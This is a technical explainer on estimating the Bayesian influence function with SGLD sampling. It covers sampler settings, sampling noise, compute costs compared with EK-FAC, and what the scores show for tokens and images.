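An undamped inverse would give a direction of curvature 0.5 a thousand times the weight of a direction of curvature 500. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the ratio is about 11. How close the scores then are to gradient similarity depends on the network's curvatures, which can't be determined from the settings. Besides the leading term, the score includes the trace term, which becomes $-\mathrm{tr}(H_\phi H_i)/2\gamma^2$ in the flat limit. Dividing by $\gamma^2$ makes each direction's contribution small, but the trace adds up contributions from as many directions as the network has weights, which can be millions.

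Kreer and colleagues describe the damping in the local BIF as vanishing, since the Hessian of the summed loss grows with the data while $\gamma$ stays fixed. That holds when every example counts in full ($\beta=1$). On the 47,500 training images of the CIFAR-10 experiment, $\beta=1$ would have put the threshold at 0.21, but they chose an $n\beta$ of 200, which raised it by a factor of more than 200. In the same experiment they ran EK-FAC with a damping of $10^{-8}$, so the two methods treated flat directions very differently. Both $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ are part of the score's definition, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them. They suggest varying both to see how influence changes between coarse and fine views of the loss landscape.

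## Sampling the local posterior

Estimating the BIF requires many sets of weights drawn from the local posterior. Kreer and colleagues draw them with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Like ordinary training, SGLD moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples, but it also adds random noise at every step, so the weights keep moving instead of settling at a minimum. If the steps are small enough, the weights it visits approximate a sample from the target distribution, here the local posterior.

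The sampler came from research on the local learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerated excess loss goes to zero. Estimating that coefficient requires only the average training loss over the draws, while computing the BIF requires the loss of each example at each draw.

### One step of the sampler

From weights $w$, SGLD moves to

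$$w'=w-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B}\nabla\ell_k(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $B$ is a random minibatch of $m$ training examples, and $\eta$ contains an independent standard normal number for each weight. The sum estimates the gradient of the training loss, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards the trained weights $w^*$.

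The factors $\epsilon/2$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$ balance the pull against the noise. Take one direction in which the average loss has curvature $h$, and let $\kappa=n\beta h+\gamma$. Ignoring minibatch noise, a displacement $u$ in that direction becomes $(1-\epsilon\kappa/2)\,u+\sqrt\epsilon\,\eta$ after one step. Its variance $V$ stops changing when $V=(1-\epsilon\kappa/2)^2V+\epsilon$, so

$$V=\frac1\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{1-\epsilon\kappa/4}.$$

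The local posterior has variance $1/\kappa$ in this direction. SGLD therefore matches it only in the limit of small steps and otherwise spreads the weights too widely. Its variance is 2.6% too large at $\epsilon\kappa=0.1$ and twice the correct value at $\epsilon\kappa=2$. The sampler diverges when $\epsilon\kappa\geq 4$.

### The full estimator

The estimator uses $C$ separate runs of the sampler, called chains. Each chain discards the weights from its first $b$ steps, called burn-in, and then records $T$ draws.

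1. Set $w$ to the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take $b$ SGLD steps without recording anything.
3. Take one more step. At the new weights, compute the loss of every training example to be scored and the value of every observable. Store them in column $(c-1)T+t$ of two tables, $L$ for the losses and $\Phi$ for the observables, where $c$ is the number of the chain and $t$ the number of the draw.
4. Repeat step 3 until the chain has $T$ draws, then return to step 1 for the next chain, with fresh random numbers.
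5. Compute the mean of each row over all $CT$ columns, and then

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=-\frac{1}{CT-1}\sum_{r=1}^{CT}\big(L_{ir}-\bar L_i\big)\big(\Phi_{jr}-\bar\Phi_j\big).$$

A row of $L$ is the loss trace of one example. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by the standard deviations of the two rows gives the posterior correlation instead.

The version that Kreer and colleagues print differs in several places. It stores draws in column $(c-1)C+t$, which is correct only if the number of chains equals the number of draws per chain. With 4 chains of 500 draws, the second chain would overwrite all but the first four draws of the first chain, and the last chain would end at column 512, leaving 1,488 of the 2,000 columns at zero. Every row would then be a block of positive losses followed by zeros, which would make almost any two examples look strongly correlated. The last line also returns the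 covariance without the minus sign, although the stated output is the BIF, so helpful examples would appear harmful. The loop has no burn-in and records the losses before taking a step, so the first draw of every chain is $w^*$. The experiments used a software library, DevInterp, so these errors may not have affected the published results.

The minibatches in the update and the examples in $L$ have separate roles and may come from different data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who use the same sampler to detect anomalous model behaviour, split their data so that no example is used both in the sampler's updates and as a reference for the scores.

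### Choosing the settings

The table gives the main settings published by Kreer and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them as $2/(\epsilon\gamma)$. For the plain update above, this is the number of steps over which the correlation between positions along a flat direction falls by a factor of about 2.7.

| Run | $m$ | $C$ | $T$ | $b$ | $\epsilon$ | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Correlation time |
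|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, an image classifier (ImageNet) | 256 | 15 | 1,000 | 10 | $10^{-4}$ | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Pythia-2.8B, word-level attribution | 64 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 2,000 | 7,000 | 357 |
| Pythia models of several sizes, cost comparison | 32 | 4 | 500 | 0 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 30 | 300 | 1,333 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 retraining | 1,024 | 4 | 100 | 0 | $10^{-5}$ | 200 | 10,000 | 20 |
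| Pythia-14M, fine-tuning on Wikipedia | 128 | 4 | 300 | 150 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 800 | 50,000 | 20 |

The direction of highest curvature limits the step size. With the CIFAR-10 settings, $\epsilon\kappa$ reaches 4 at a curvature of about 1,950, and plain SGLD would diverge in any direction with higher curvature. When sampling diverges, the loss trace spikes sharply and the run often ends in invalid numbers. A step size somewhat below the limit causes an error that is harder to notice, because the trace looks stable while the weights spread too widely. If the step size is far too small, the trace barely leaves its starting value. Larger models have generally needed smaller steps. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used a step size of $10^{-7}$ for a model with 9 billion weights.

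The number format also limits how small a sampling step can be. Kreer and colleagues ran their comparison of computing requirements in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. The noise in one step of that run has a standard deviation of 0.0022, so rounding would usually erase the step for a weight in that range. Smaller weights are less affected because the format spaces smaller numbers more finely.

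With a single step size, steep directions force the steps to be small, so flat directions take many steps to explore. RMSprop-SGLD gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $v$ of the weight's squared gradient and replaces $\epsilon$ by $\epsilon/(\sqrt v+a)$ in both the drift term and the noise, where the small constant $a$ prevents division by zero. Weights with larger gradients therefore take smaller steps. The usual implementation omits a correction for step sizes that change during the run, so it only approximates the intended distribution. Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioning of this kind gave better results over a wider range of settings.

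The localisation strength $\gamma$ and the effective sample count $n\beta$ determine the level at which the loss trace should settle. For a quadratic loss at a minimum, the average training loss rises above its starting value by

$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma},$$

where the sum runs over the directions and $h_i$ is the curvature of the average loss in each. In the CIFAR-10 run, a direction with curvature far above 50 adds almost $1/400$. A thousand such directions would add about 2.5, which is more than the loss of 2.3 that a classifier gets by guessing among ten classes. A trace that settles near the guessing level therefore comes from models that no longer resemble the trained one. If $\gamma$ is too small, the trace may keep climbing and never settle. If $\gamma$ is very large, the trace levels off almost at once, only slightly above its start, and the scores approach gradient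 similarity. A trace that falls below its start usually means that the checkpoint had not converged, so the sampler is training it further. A larger $n\beta$ strengthens that effect.

Longer runs do not remove the influence of these settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the learning coefficient of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the sampler. The estimate varied log-linearly with $\gamma$ at each step size.

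Smaller batches add more unwanted noise. If a weight's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ across examples, the variance of the minibatch noise is $\epsilon(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/4m$ times that of the deliberate noise, or about $0.0001\,\sigma^2$ times in the CIFAR-10 run and $0.0125\,\sigma^2$ times in the Pythia-2.8B run. Too small a batch makes the trace higher and more erratic, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a weak $\gamma$. Repeating the run with a larger batch separates the two causes, because only the batch noise would shrink.

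Burn-in matters because every chain starts at the trained weights, where the losses are unusually low. As the weights spread out, most losses rise together, which adds a positive correlation between examples that may have little in common. In the compute comparison, the correlation time is 1,333 steps, but each chain has only 500 steps and no burn-in. Under the plain update, the variance in a flat direction would reach 53% of its stationary value by the end of the chain. Kreer and colleagues swept $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ on CIFAR-10 with 0 and 100 burn-in steps. Some chains diverged, but with 100 burn-in steps the scores were stable wherever the loss trace had converged.

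Running several chains helps to show whether the result depends on the random numbers. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* suggests 4 to 8 chains, with 200 to 1,000 draws per chain and 100 to 500 burn-in steps. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found a single chain sufficient for all their experiments, but their scores average over a whole reference set, which is easier than ranking individual training examples.

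The sampler can also hold some weights fixed. In their language experiments, Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights vary, except in the cost comparison and one set of word-level examples, where the multilayer-perceptron weights varied as well. Restricting the weights makes the sampling problem smaller, but it also changes what the BIF measures. If an example affects a query only through fixed weights, the BIF cannot detect the connection, and the omission does not show up in the loss trace.

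### Sampling noise

Two unrelated loss traces have some correlation by chance. With $N$ independent draws and a true correlation of zero, the estimated correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$. This is 0.05 for the 400 draws of the CIFAR-10 run, 0.022 for 2,000 draws and 0.014 for the 5,000 draws of the Pythia-2.8B run. A correlation smaller than this cannot be distinguished from zero, and even one twice as large is weak evidence if it is the largest of many. If errors were independent across images, the largest correlation between a query and 47,500 unrelated training images would be about 0.2 at 400 draws.

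Successive draws are not independent, which raises the noise. Suppose that each of two traces has a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbouring draws, and that this correlation decays geometrically. The $N$ draws are then worth about

$$N\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

independent ones for estimating the correlation between the traces. At $\rho=0.9$, 400 draws are worth 42, and the noise rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Under the plain update with the CIFAR-10 settings, a flat direction has $\rho=0.95$. If such directions dominated both traces, the 400 draws would be worth about 20, and the noise would be 0.22. The true figure depends on the network's curvatures and on preconditioning, because steep directions lose their correlation faster. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* accordingly advises reporting the effective sample size, since it matters more than the raw number of draws.

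Pooling chains can add another error. If the chains settle in different regions, their average losses differ, and the pooled covariance includes the covariance of those averages. Suppose that a tenth of each trace's variance lies between the chains. With four chains, there are only four averages per trace, so the correlation between two traces' averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.58. This adds an error of about 0.06 to the pooled correlation, which is more than the noise from 400 independent draws. Subtracting each chain's mean removes the error, but it also discards real covariance if the local posterior has several regions. In their language retraining test, Kreer and colleagues treat all draws as a single chain because duplicate draws are unlikely, but chains can differ even without duplicate draws.

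Correlating an example's loss trace from one chain with a query's trace from another measures the noise directly. The chains use independent random numbers, so the true correlation is zero once both have settled. The spread of these correlations over many pairs shows how large a chance correlation can be, including the effect of correlated draws within a chain. If their average is clearly above zero, the traces probably still include the rise in loss that all chains share as they move away from the trained weights.

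### Why the convergence theorems do not apply

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that SGLD provably converges to its target if the step size decays over time, but only under assumptions that neural networks typically violate. In practice, the step size also stays fixed. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) checks the assumptions for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between. The convergence theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. With squared error and $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the gradient exceeds that limit when there are two or more layers.

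The model with output $w^2$ from the previous section shows the problem. Its posterior is proportional to $e^{-2w^4}$, and without noise an SGLD step multiplies $w$ by $1-4\epsilon w^2$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, a step from any $|w|$ beyond about 7.1 lands farther from zero, and each further step overshoots by more. A chain that runs forever will eventually reach that region and diverge. But the region's posterior probability is only about $e^{-5000}$, so a chain of practical length that starts near zero will almost certainly never enter it.

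This suggests why local sampling can work without a guarantee, but it does not prove that it works in a large network. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem, and they think the region that chains actually explore is central to explaining it.

### Tests against known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks because the exact local learning coefficient is known for them. For a network at an optimum $w_0$, they ran a sampler, computed the average rise in training loss, multiplied it by $n\beta$ and compared the result with the exact coefficient. The main tests covered four sizes of network, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, with 100 networks per size. Each run used a single chain of 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90% as burn-in.

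The samplers compared were plain SGLD, RMSprop-SGLD, a version modelled on the Adam optimiser, and two that use momentum. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but a substantial share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSprop-SGLD and the Adam version were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs, and ranked networks correctly more often. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 weights than at 10 million, and narrower at 100 million.

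RMSprop-SGLD fails more visibly than the Adam version. Above a certain step size, its loss trace shows large spikes and its coefficients rise far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its trace. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the sudden failure an advantage, since users of real networks have no exact answer to check against. They found the same pattern in a small language model with four attention layers. RMSprop-SGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training and returned invalid numbers when the step was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong ones.

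The samplers' accuracy also depended on the shape of the minimum. At the most degenerate optima, plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient, and larger steps mainly caused more numerical failures. At typical, less degenerate optima, plain SGLD was accurate, while RMSprop-SGLD and the Adam version consistently overestimated the coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. The momentum samplers performed best overall, but the comparison only included networks with at most about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact coefficient at typical optima takes too much computation for larger ones.

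The benchmark supports preconditioning, but it is only indirect evidence for the BIF. It tests the average of the total loss, while the BIF depends on covariances between individual losses. A sampler could get the average right even if its draws were too strongly correlated to give reliable covariances. Deep linear networks also have a simpler kind of degeneracy than neural networks in general.

### How far the draws move in large language models

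Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report a more basic difficulty in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Under the standard localisation, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the prior, and the training loss had almost no effect on them.

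Either outcome would be a problem for attribution. If the predictions change, the covariances describe models that behave differently from the one under study. If only the prior remains, the scores come close to gradient similarity. The finding by Ji and colleagues shows that a stable loss trace is not enough to validate the sampling, so users should also compare the sampled models' predictions with those of the original. It does not show that the published BIF runs failed, because Ji and colleagues estimated learning coefficients rather than influence and used their own measurements of the model.

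They address this by varying one component at a time, either an attention head or a multilayer perceptron, and accepting only weights inside a region where the predictions are preserved. They scale each displacement by the typical size of the weights it changes, whereas the standard method uses one $\gamma$ for all weights. They also evaluate a quadratic approximation of the loss on the same draws to separate the contribution of curvature from other effects. They find that much of what a less confined sampler picks up beyond curvature comes from leaving the region. Some of the BIF's sensitivity to more than gradients and curvature could likewise come from draws that have moved too far.

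Most diagnostics check only whether the estimate has stopped changing. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) estimated a matrix called a kernel for each of many small machines, using 4 chains of 3,000 steps after 500 burn-in steps, with full gradients instead of minibatches. It compared each kernel's running estimate with its final one on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The most similar pair of different machines in a reference set of 2,216 scored 0.995, so a score of 0.999 between the running and final estimates was enough to tell a machine from its neighbours. The same check would suit a matrix of BIF scores, with the differences between queries determining how close the estimates must be. However, a running estimate shares draws with the final one, so their similarity must approach 1 even if all the chains have the same bias. Comparing estimates from separate chains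 avoids the shared draws, but detecting a shared bias requires a different sampler or step size.

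## Time and memory

Estimating the BIF takes many runs of the model, because every draw requires recomputing the loss on each training example and each query. EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the inverse Hessian, processes the examples and queries far less often, but it needs a long preparation before it can score any examples. Which method takes less compute depends on the number of examples and queries and the size of the model.

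### The cost formulas

Kreer and colleagues compare the two methods with the formulas below. Here $n$ is the number of training examples to score, $q$ the number of queries, $N$ the total number of draws and $d$ the number of weights. EK-FAC's preparation step uses $N_{\text{fit}}$ examples, and layer $l$ has $M_l$ inputs and $P_l$ outputs.

| Cost | BIF | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | none | $N_{\text{fit}}\,d+\sum_l(M_l^3+P_l^3)$ |
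| Scoring time | $N(n+q)\,d$ | $nq\,d$ |
| Numbers to store | $N(n+q)$ | $\sum_l(M_l^2+P_l^2)$ |

The formula for the BIF's scoring time includes one forward pass (a single run of the model on one example) per example and draw. It omits the sampler's own gradients, one minibatch per step, which matter when there are few examples to score. A gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes. The storage is for the loss traces. When there are more draws than examples, a running estimate of the covariances takes less space, at most $(n+q)^2$ numbers.

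EK-FAC's preparation takes two passes over the fitting data, one to collect the small matrices for each layer and one to compute the eigenvalue correction. The cubic term comes from finding the matrices' principal directions, which Kreer and colleagues call the main bottleneck. Their formula leaves out the work of rotating each example's gradient into those directions during the second pass. As a plain matrix product, the rotation takes $MP(M+P)$ multiplications per layer and example. In Pythia-2.8B, a multilayer-perceptron matrix connects 2,560 units with 10,240, and the rotation takes about 28 times as much computation as that layer's gradient on a text of 150 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads). In Pythia-14M, where the widths are 128 and 512, it takes only 1.4 times as much.

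The storage formula also omits the gradient sizes measured in the second pass, one for each weight in the layer. Including these, Grosse and colleagues put the extra storage for a layer at $M/P+P/M+1$ times its number of weights, or 5.25 times for the Pythia-2.8B matrix. The ratio can be higher for whole models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports about 70 billion stored values for a model with 7 billion weights and 320 billion for one with 35 billion. Splitting each layer's matrices into smaller blocks saves memory but slightly reduces accuracy. Scores computed with two and four blocks correlated at 0.95 and 0.93 with those of the full version.

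### The Pythia benchmark

Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models of increasing size, using one machine with four A100 GPUs. They measured the influence of 400 sequences from the Pile, Pythia's training data, on 18 prompts with completions. They cut or padded every sequence to 150 tokens. The BIF used four chains of 500 draws each. For the largest models, it was about two orders of magnitude faster than EK-FAC, and the gap widened with model size.

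Both methods had the same peak GPU memory, but EK-FAC ran out of memory without its software's strongest memory-saving option, which stores values in 16 bits and moves part of the work to the slower CPU. EK-FAC's fitted factors for Pythia-2.8B took 41 GiB on disk. The BIF's loss traces for 418 sequences and 2,000 draws contain 836,000 numbers, or about 3 megabytes. Storing a separate trace for every token would take about half a gigabyte.

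The Pile is too large to process in full, so Kreer and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on a subset of 1,000,000 data points. The table gives the estimated work for Pythia-2.8B, measured in forward passes on one sequence. The estimate is based on the layer widths and assumes that both fitting passes covered the whole subset at 150 tokens per data point and that EK-FAC was applied only to the multilayer-perceptron layers.

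| Step | Work | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| BIF: losses | 418 sequences at 2,000 draws | 0.84 million |
| BIF: sampling | 64,000 sequence gradients | 0.19 million |
| EK-FAC: gradients for fitting | 2 million sequence gradients | 6 million |
| EK-FAC: collecting the layer matrices | 1 million sequences | 2.5 million |
| EK-FAC: rotating the gradients | 1 million sequences | 51 million |
| EK-FAC: scoring | 400 sequences against 18 queries | under 0.01 million |

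The totals are about 1 million for the BIF and 60 million for EK-FAC, which is roughly the gap that Kreer and colleagues measured. Finding the principal directions adds only a few thousand forward passes by operation count, although GPUs handle that step poorly. Almost all of EK-FAC's compute therefore scales with the number of fitting points. Using 100,000 points instead of a million would reduce the ratio of EK-FAC's total to the BIF's from nearly 60 to about 6. The software could also rotate each token's input and error signal before multiplying them, instead of rotating the finished gradient. That would cut the 51 million to about 3 million and the ratio at a million points to about 11. With both changes, the two methods would need about the same compute.

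The number of fitting points EK-FAC needs has to be found by experiment. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on language models trained with and without sentences that show a particular grammatical feature. It used K-FAC, which skips the second fitting pass and therefore the rotation. The K-FAC scores had rank correlations of at least 0.97 with EK-FAC's. Fitting and scoring on 500,000 sentences instead of 5 million changed the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the feature by at most 4 percentage points.

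The small number of training sequences also favours the BIF. Each further sequence adds 2,000 forward passes to the BIF's compute and one gradient computation to EK-FAC's. Based on the counts in the table, EK-FAC takes less compute beyond about 30,000 sequences, or 4.5 million tokens.

### Scoring individual tokens

The BIF gives a score for each pair of a training token and a query token, because a single forward pass returns the loss of every token in the sequence. Kreer and colleagues' EK-FAC software instead gives the effect of each training token on a whole completion. Splitting that effect by training token adds almost no computation to the ordinary gradient, so token-level scoring does not explain why EK-FAC was slow in the benchmark.

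Matching the BIF's output would take more work. Each completion token would become a separate query, up to 2,700 of them, and each training token's loss would need its own backward pass. Kreer and colleagues consider this impractical, mainly because of memory. If the machine could hold about 300 query gradients at a time, the 60,000 training tokens would need nine rounds of backward passes, or 540,000 passes. That is about as much computation as the whole BIF run, not counting the computation needed to fit the factors. The BIF therefore has an advantage in token-level scoring, but by a factor of about two rather than a hundred.

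### Many queries

Kreer and colleagues conclude that classical methods are more efficient when many queries share one fit. By their own formulas, this holds only if the queries also share the training gradients. If EK-FAC recomputes those gradients for every query, each extra query takes $n$ gradients, one per training example, whereas the BIF takes $N$ forward passes, one per draw. With 2,000 draws, the BIF then needs less compute per extra query once there are more than about 670 training examples.

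In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Kreer and colleagues scored up to 47,500 training images against 10,000 test images, and EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. EK-FAC could not have been faster if it had recomputed a gradient for every pair, because that would have taken 475 million gradients, against 23 million forward passes for the BIF's 400 draws. Kreer and colleagues attribute the result to the small network, which makes EK-FAC's fit quick. The number of images also matters, because the BIF runs the network on all 57,500 images at every draw.

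One way to share gradients is to process many queries in a single pass over the training data. A full gradient of Pythia-2.8B takes 5.6 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so the 400 gradients in the benchmark would fill 2.2 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues found that loading gradients from disk was slower than computing them again, so they compressed the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining* used the same approach because its budget allowed only one pass over 5 million documents. Time and memory still grow with the number of queries, and each later batch of queries needs another pass.

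The alternative is to shorten the training gradients by random projection and keep them. Sindlinger and colleagues describe two ways of doing this for K-FAC. The more accurate one applies the full curvature correction and then projects the result. The other needs less computation because it merges the correction with the projection, without building the full corrected gradient. On average, 55.9% of the top ten sentences had the target feature with the first method and 54.1% with the second. With either method, a new query needs only its own gradient and one short dot product per training example. Sharing gradients by compressing the queries agreed less well with these two methods, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. But that comparison covered only 16 query pairs per grammatical feature, and Grosse and colleagues had found the error from the same degree of compression negligible.

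A BIF user who wants to add queries later can similarly store the sampled weights or regenerate them. Storing all 2,000 sets for Pythia-2.8B would take about 11 terabytes. Running the sampler again with the same random numbers would take 64,000 gradients, plus 2,000 forward passes per new query. The stored loss traces of the training examples remain valid if the rerun reproduces the same weights.

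### The cost of choosing settings

The benchmark times a single run with settings already chosen. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that both methods need calibration, which could take up most of the total time. They found the software's defaults adequate for EK-FAC, though the choice of fitting data also affects its scores. When Sindlinger and colleagues changed the damping tenfold, the average share of correct sentences changed by at most 1.4 points.

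The BIF needs more tuning. Kreer and colleagues' sweep on CIFAR-10 covered 40 combinations of settings, and for the fine-tuned Pythia-14M they reported the best result of a wide search. A user who tunes by watching only the training loss can skip computing the per-example losses, so each trial requires only the sampling. Forty such trials at the size of the Pythia benchmark would still take about 7.7 million forward passes, more than seven times as many as the benchmark run. Judging the settings by retraining would take far more computation.

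The benchmark used the same settings for all Pythia sizes, and its chains were probably too short to settle. Adding 2,000 burn-in steps to each of the four chains would raise the BIF's total from about 1 million to 1.8 million forward passes. That many steps would let a flat direction reach about 95% of its final variance. Kreer and colleagues call their settings conservative because fewer draws gave interpretable results on the larger models.

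### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

An index of shortened gradients can cover an entire pretraining corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes one built with TrackStar for a model with 8 billion weights. The corpus has 160 billion tokens in 365 million examples. TrackStar computes each example's gradient once, reduces it to 65,536 numbers and saves it for all future queries. At four bytes per number, the index takes 96 terabytes, or 87 in binary units, which matches the 87 TB that Kreer and colleagues cite. Computing it takes one gradient pass over the corpus, about half the computation of the model's two-epoch training run.

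The projection can take a lot of memory. Reducing one Pythia-2.8B layer matrix of 26 million weights to 4,096 numbers with an ordinary random matrix would require a matrix with 107 billion entries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduces LoGra, which projects the layer's inputs and outputs separately and so needs only two matrices with 0.8 million entries in total. LoGra stores the shortened gradients in a database and compares each query with them. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that reading this database from disk is the main delay in answering a query. At 10 gigabytes per second, one scan of TrackStar's index would take about two and a half hours. Keeping more numbers per gradient improves the scores, but it enlarges both the database and the curvature matrix, whose size grows with the square of the shortened gradient's length. *LoRIF* saves space by storing each shortened gradient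 as a product of smaller matrices.

The BIF has no comparable index that later queries can reuse without running the model with the sampled weights. Computing loss traces for TrackStar's corpus with 2,000 draws would take 2,000 forward passes over all 160 billion tokens, which is more than 300 times the computation of the original training run. Even a partial search over 10 million sequences, the minimum that Grosse and colleagues scanned for most of their experiments, would need 20 billion forward passes. A user with a large corpus therefore has to select candidates first, for example by word overlap with the query. Grosse and colleagues tried such a filter and warn that it misses training text that is related in meaning but shares few words with the query.

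In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion weights as the current limits of the BIF. TrackStar's corpus is 3,200 times that token limit. Kreer and colleagues suggest that better covariance estimators could reduce the number of forward passes.

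## What the scores show for tokens, images and groups of examples

The sampler's loss traces give a matrix of scores, with training examples along one side and queries along the other. Each entry is the covariance between a training example's trace and a query's trace, which is the BIF with its sign reversed.

### Covariance or correlation

A few examples whose losses vary widely across draws can dominate the raw matrix. In this invented case, four draws give one loss trace for a query and one for each of two training examples.

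| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Covariance with query | Correlation with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Example A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| Example B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.58 |

The loss on A rises and falls exactly with the query's loss. B's loss has ten times as much covariance with the query's loss as A's does, but three quarters of that comes from the one draw in which B's loss jumped to 6. A ranking by covariance would put B first for almost any query, because B's loss varies so much.

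Kreer and colleagues therefore use the posterior correlation, which always lies between $-1$ and 1, for all their pictures and examples. It divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the query and the training example. Only the second division affects the ranking of training examples for a given query, and here it moves A ahead of B.

Normalising discards the size of the effect. The BIF is the rate at which the query's average loss changes as an example gains weight, which a correlation does not measure. An example whose loss barely moves can have a correlation of 0.9 with a query and almost no influence on it. Covariances also add up, unlike correlations, so the influence of a group of examples is the sum of their separate influences.

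The volatility itself can help identify mislabelled examples. In *The Loss Kernel* (2025), Adam, Furman and Hoogland trained the image classifier Inception-v1 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 1,000 of the images wrong labels. The loss variance under the local posterior averaged 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one about 96% of the time. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it, which requires precise weights, so small changes to them disturb the fit. Normalising erases this signal because it sets every example's score with itself to 1.

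### Scores for single tokens

One forward pass returns the loss of every token, so scoring single tokens takes more storage and multiplication but no further runs of the model. Two texts of 150 tokens each have 22,201 scores between them, one for each pair of predicted tokens, and these scores sum to the score for the two texts.

EK-FAC's "per-token influence" corresponds to the sum of these scores over all the query's tokens. That sum can be close to zero when a training token helps with some of the query's tokens and hurts others, so the token-by-token matrix shows effects that cancel out in EK-FAC's version.

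Kreer and colleagues computed per-token correlations for Pythia-2.8B on text from the Pile, using 5,000 draws in which the attention weights varied. The token "She" correlated strongly with its French counterpart "elle", and "3" with "three". "Objectives" correlated with "goals", "motives" and the first part of "Maximizing". Other examples included pairs of countries, pairs of years, and pairs of words with the same part of speech.

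These patterns show that the scores are not noise, but the patterns have more than one possible explanation. A language model predicts the next token by comparing its final internal state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and words of similar meaning tend to have similar vectors. Any change to the attention weights that moves the state towards "goals" will therefore also tend to move it towards "objectives". The losses on the two words would then fall together, whichever texts the model learned each word from.

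The results were much harder to interpret when the query was a whole completion. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 Pile sequences against an assistant's answer describing its objective function as helping humans. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC returned top sequences that were clearly related to the answer. Much of the BIF came from shared or related words: full stops matched full stops, "service" matched "services" and "serving", and "myself" matched "my". Grosse and colleagues had also found that word overlap dominated in their smaller models. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the poor result came from the model's modest size, the small pool of sequences, and the need to add up scores over the completion to match EK-FAC. The small pool alone seems enough to explain the result, since 400 sequences from a corpus as large as the Pile are unlikely to include one about an assistant's goals.

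In the same comparison, repeating EK-FAC with identical settings sometimes gave different results, probably because its fitting step samples answers from the model. The BIF's results were more consistent, even across different sampler settings.

### Images

For Inception-v1, Kreer and colleagues ran 15 chains of 1,000 draws and compared the most influential ImageNet training images with those that EK-FAC selected. In three of the four examples they discuss in detail, both methods ranked the same image first. The top images usually showed the same kind of object as the query, such as fox terriers for a fox terrier. Some came from neighbouring classes, including oranges and apples for a lemon, and a camera and household appliances for a rotary telephone.

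The BIF and EK-FAC differed on which training images are harmful. The BIF scored images of oranges as helping the network recognise a lemon, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. The same reversal occurred for a query showing a seabird. The BIF also produced few strongly harmful scores. Its most harmful images typically had scores about a tenth the size of its most helpful ones. EK-FAC's most harmful and most helpful scores were often similar in size, and its most harmful images were easier to interpret than the BIF's.

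Kreer and colleagues suggest that both signs may be correct at different resolutions. Any picture of fruit helps a network that is still learning to tell fruit from everything else, but a picture of an orange may hinder one that is learning to tell lemons from oranges. Under this explanation, their sampler settings gave a coarse view, which would also explain the lack of strong negative scores. They did not test the idea but propose doing so by varying the settings.

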